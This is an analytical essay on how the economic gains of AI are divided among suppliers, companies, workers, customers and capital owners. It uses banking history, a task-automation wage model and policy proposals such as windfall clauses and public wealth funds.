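Investors in data centres and AI developers are betting that suppliers will keep a good share of the gains, but prices in 2026 suggest that competition is already reducing that share. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. On 30 July, five weeks after announcing its small model GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI's own chart implies that without the cut the model would have compared badly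 with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Companies' bills show a smaller drop, as one would expect if they use a mixture of models. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports payment data from the finance company Ramp showing that the effective price firms paid per token fell by 41% between March and early September. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

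These figures don't mean that a bank's AI bill falls 13-fold a year. A bank may keep moving to better models instead of buying last year's performance more cheaply, and an AI agent that checks several systems before it answers uses far more tokens than a chatbot.

If the $3-per-account supplier charge in the four-bank example fell by 41%, each bank would save $1.23 per account, and customers would receive 98 cents of it. This assumes the banks buy directly from the developer. A bank that buys a finished chatbot from a software company gets the lower price only if that company passes it on.

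Some of the money seems to be going to the owners of AI chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices fell during 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. An earlier Axios article, *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026), suggested that weak demand might be making tokens cheaper. The rise in chip rents makes that less likely, though rents also depend on how quickly companies can build data centres.

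Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has faced a squeeze of this kind. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. US banks spend about $160 billion a quarter on running costs, so even if Anthropic sold only to banks, its revenue would be about a tenth of their spending.

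Employees can gain even when their company runs an operating loss. Anthropic's stock market flotation is set to make its average employee worth more than $40 million, according to Fortune. This is rent sharing on a far larger scale than any bank teller saw, although the figure reflects investors' hopes about future profits and could shrink if those profits don't appear. It also fits the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), in which workers who are needed both to build AI and to use it gain the most. In that model, people whose work AI can do see their wages fall, both relative to others and in absolute terms.

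The history of banking is a poor guide to suppliers' profits, because hardly anyone measured what the makers of cash machines or phone systems earned from them.

### A company's saving and society's gain

Headline estimates make it easy to treat every dollar a company saves as a dollar gained by society, though few people would defend that view. Humphrey and colleagues expressed European banks' savings as a share of GDP, and forecasts of what chatbots would save banks presented the savings as a benefit without counting any offsetting losses.

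Some of a company's gain is another company's loss. About three-quarters of the value of the Pennsylvania bank's cash machine came from savings deposits that would otherwise have gone to neighbouring banks.

Another part comes from customers' time. A World Economic Forum (2020) article explains so-so technologies with the example of a supermarket self-checkout, where "the work is done by you, not paid employees". In the earlier phone menu example, the bank saved $1,400 on 1,000 customers, while the 300 customers the menu failed lost time worth about $500. Society therefore gained at most $900 from those calls, and 100 people still had a problem.

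A saving on wages also benefits society only if the people who lost their jobs find other useful work. If a bank saves $37,500 a year by cutting an agent's job and she is out of work for six months, her lost work offsets about half of the first year's saving. More than half of the former bank workers whom Craig found unemployed in the 1990s had been out of work for at least that long.

National Bank's website looked like a poor investment because its most active online customers became more expensive to serve, but each of those customers probably gained around $46 a year in convenience. Someone who judged AI only by companies' profits could miss a similar gain to customers.

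### Some tasks or all of them

In the banking cases, machines took over some tasks, but there was still plenty of work that only people could do, inside banks and outside them. That may not be true with advanced AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as that work shrinks. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task a person can.

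In their model, producing anything requires many small tasks. The tasks complement each other, in the way that a restaurant with ten cooks and one waiter serves few meals, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back everything else. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a share Φ of them. With *L* workers and *K* machines, each as fast as a worker at the tasks it can do, one simple version of the model gives total output as:

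*Y* = 1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

The wage is what one more worker would add to output:

*w* = (*Y*(1 − Φ)/*L*)²

These formulas apply while machines are plentiful for the tasks they can do, meaning that *K*/*L* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Below that ratio, some people do the same tasks as machines, output is *K* + *L*, and a worker and a machine each earn 1.

The table applies this to one worker with 10 machines, and then with 100.

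| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, 10 machines | Wage, 10 machines | Output, 100 machines | Wage, 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 1.0 |

With 10 machines, the wage rises until machines can do about 70% of tasks. Beyond that it falls, even though output keeps growing, because so little work is left for people that there are more than enough workers to do it. If machines can do 90% of tasks, going from 10 machines to 100 raises the wage from 1.2 to 30.5, because the last 10% of tasks becomes the bottleneck and only people can do it. If machines can do everything, there is no bottleneck, and the same increase in machines raises output from 11 to 101 while the wage stays at 1.

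In another case from Korinek and Suh, where tasks complement each other more strongly, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. A long history of automation with rising pay is therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising, because wages would have risen the same way whether or not a fall was coming.

Wages can fall even without full automation. In what Korinek and Suh call a "bout of automation", AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but cannot do the rest. Wages collapse at first and recover only when companies have built enough machines to make human work scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) likewise describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment, which tends to raise them.

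The table leaves out several things that could help workers. It holds the speed of workers and machines constant, but if AI also speeds up invention, wages can rise even under full automation. People may prefer a human judge or priest, and Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing. The model also assumes that everyone owns an equal share of the machines. With 100 machines and full automation, the average person is far richer than before, but someone who owns no machines has an income of 1.

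### Where the comparison fails

A cash machine could only do bank work, so a teller who lost her job could look for one in a shop or a doctor's office. General-purpose AI can affect jobs in all three places at the same time. Craig found that only about 2% of bank workers were unemployed, but that low rate depended on other industries hiring.

Earlier technologies also gave people time to adjust. The United States had about 2,000 cash machines in 1973, and the number of tellers did not start its long decline until after 2006. Klarna's assistant, by contrast, handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he had expected, although he still thought that companies were slow to put them to use. In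 2024, he had estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.55% in total over ten years.

Falling prices could hide the risk of having only a few leading AI developers. If one supplier got so far ahead that banks had no real alternative, it could charge them nearly all of the $12 they save per account. If it charged $11, banks would save only $1 after the charge, and customers in the four-bank market would get 80 cents instead of $9.60. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make charging that much harder as long as they stay close enough to the best models.

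The most important difference is that AI may be able to do the new tasks as well as the old ones. When machines took over cash handling, tellers could move into selling and advice because the machines could do neither. An AI system that handles a customer's balance enquiry may also be able to recommend a savings account, process the application and answer questions about it afterwards. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on people having an advantage in the new work. If AI can learn each new task about as quickly as people can, creating more tasks no longer protects jobs, and the histories of tellers and weavers include no such case.

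### Slow institutions or a rising share for capital

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but its effects on society to arrive more slowly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than progress in the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want researchers to ask how to make the trials faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor made the underlying argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which they compared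 AI with electricity and the internet.

The banking record gives a good deal of support to people who expect advanced AI to change work slowly. Three years after scoring software for small-business loans became widely available, 37% of a sample of the largest US banks were still not using it. Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 redundancies within about three weeks because it had misjudged its needs. The United States still had 339,200 tellers in 2025, even though customers had taken up mobile banking quickly. However, some of the delays in banking came from obstacles that are now gone. Banks had to buy cash machines and find places to put them, whereas their customers already own phones that can run an AI assistant.

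In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can replace people in all work, the share of income going to the owners of capital will rise towards 100%. That share has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Until now, they say, capital and labour have complemented each other. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, so when the rich saved more, the return on their savings fell and wages rose. Full automation would end this, because robots would stay useful however many there were. The last row of the table above shows the same effect.

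Who gained would then depend on who already owned capital. Trammell and Patel compare inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the US, it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and much of what poorer households own is housing, which would do little to produce robots or computing power. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that others cannot. The share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

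The gap between average and high-yield savings accounts is a small example of unequal returns on savings. Such gaps would matter much more if wages disappeared, though better financial software could make it easier for small savers to find good rates.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from the claim that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The second claim does not follow from the first alone. Labour's share can fall almost to zero while wages hold steady or even rise, if total income grows fast enough. Governments could also spread ownership of capital, for example through a public wealth fund, instead of taxing it.

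The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive, while Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with the years before it. They disagree over whether the bottlenecks are permanent. If human institutions always control some necessary step, people keep the scarce 10% in the table. If AI can eventually redesign the institutions or work around them, slow change only delays the fall in wages. The banking record cannot settle this, because no bank has yet automated all of its work.

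### Proposals for sharing the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding commitment, before they become enormously profitable, to give away a large part of any profits above some very high level, such as 1% of world output. The expected cost of signing early is low because nobody knows which company, if any, will earn that much.

A windfall clause would address the case in which one supplier captures most of the gains, but it would never have applied to a bank. The threshold would be about $1.2 trillion a year, or 1% of world output of roughly $120 trillion, while all US banks together earn around $300 billion. Banking's gains were spread over thousands of firms and millions of accounts, in amounts too small to reach that threshold. If AI's gains spread in the same way, a windfall clause would collect nothing, even if most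 households gained very little.

OpenAI published a broader set of ideas on 6 April 2026. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents them as a way to start a conversation, and OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly and faster development of the electricity grid. *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week* adds that OpenAI proposes shifting taxes from wages to company profits, capital gains and automated labour. The fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses and give every American a stake, with some of the initial money coming from AI companies.

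A wealth fund would help people who own no shares, and who therefore received nothing when Barclays returned £3.7 billion to its shareholders for 2025. But if a British fund had owned 5% of Barclays, its share of that money would have been £185 million, or about £3.40 for each adult. To replace a lost wage, a fund would need to own a substantial part of the whole economy.

The fast-response safety net fits the best-documented harm to bank workers, which fell heavily on a small number of people. Their losses barely changed total employment, so a programme that waited for the national unemployment rate to rise would have missed them. The safety net would do less for young people who were never hired as tellers, because they have no lost wage to replace.

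Shifting taxes away from wages could discourage so-so automation. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so if an agent costs a bank $5 a call, about 36 cents of that is tax. A machine that costs $4.80 a call saves the bank 20 cents, even though it uses more real resources than the $4.64 of labour it replaces. Removing the payroll tax would end this distortion. A separate tax on automated labour would go further, but it might also have discouraged useful machines such as cash dispensers, which let customers withdraw money at midnight.

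Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, read the paper as a request from OpenAI's chief executive for Washington to tax AI's winners, and noted that it resembled ideas from Jamie Dimon. Dimon can consistently hold that customers will benefit most and that some workers will need help, since these are different people. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Unlike signing a windfall clause, proposing generous policies for governments to carry out does not commit a company to anything.

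Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would work even if no single company earned a windfall, because it would apply to the owners of all kinds of capital. They think it has to be global because capital can move to wherever taxes are lowest. Governments have struggled to agree on much smaller measures.

None of these proposals would have fixed the two most common ways bank customers missed out. Savers who stay in low-paying accounts need an easy way to move, such as Britain's Current Account Switch Service, or a rule that banks tell them what they are losing. Customers who can't get help from a phone menu or chatbot need a way to reach a person, as Spain's new law requires. A pensioner could receive a yearly payment from a wealth fund and still be unable to find anyone who will correct a mistake on her account.
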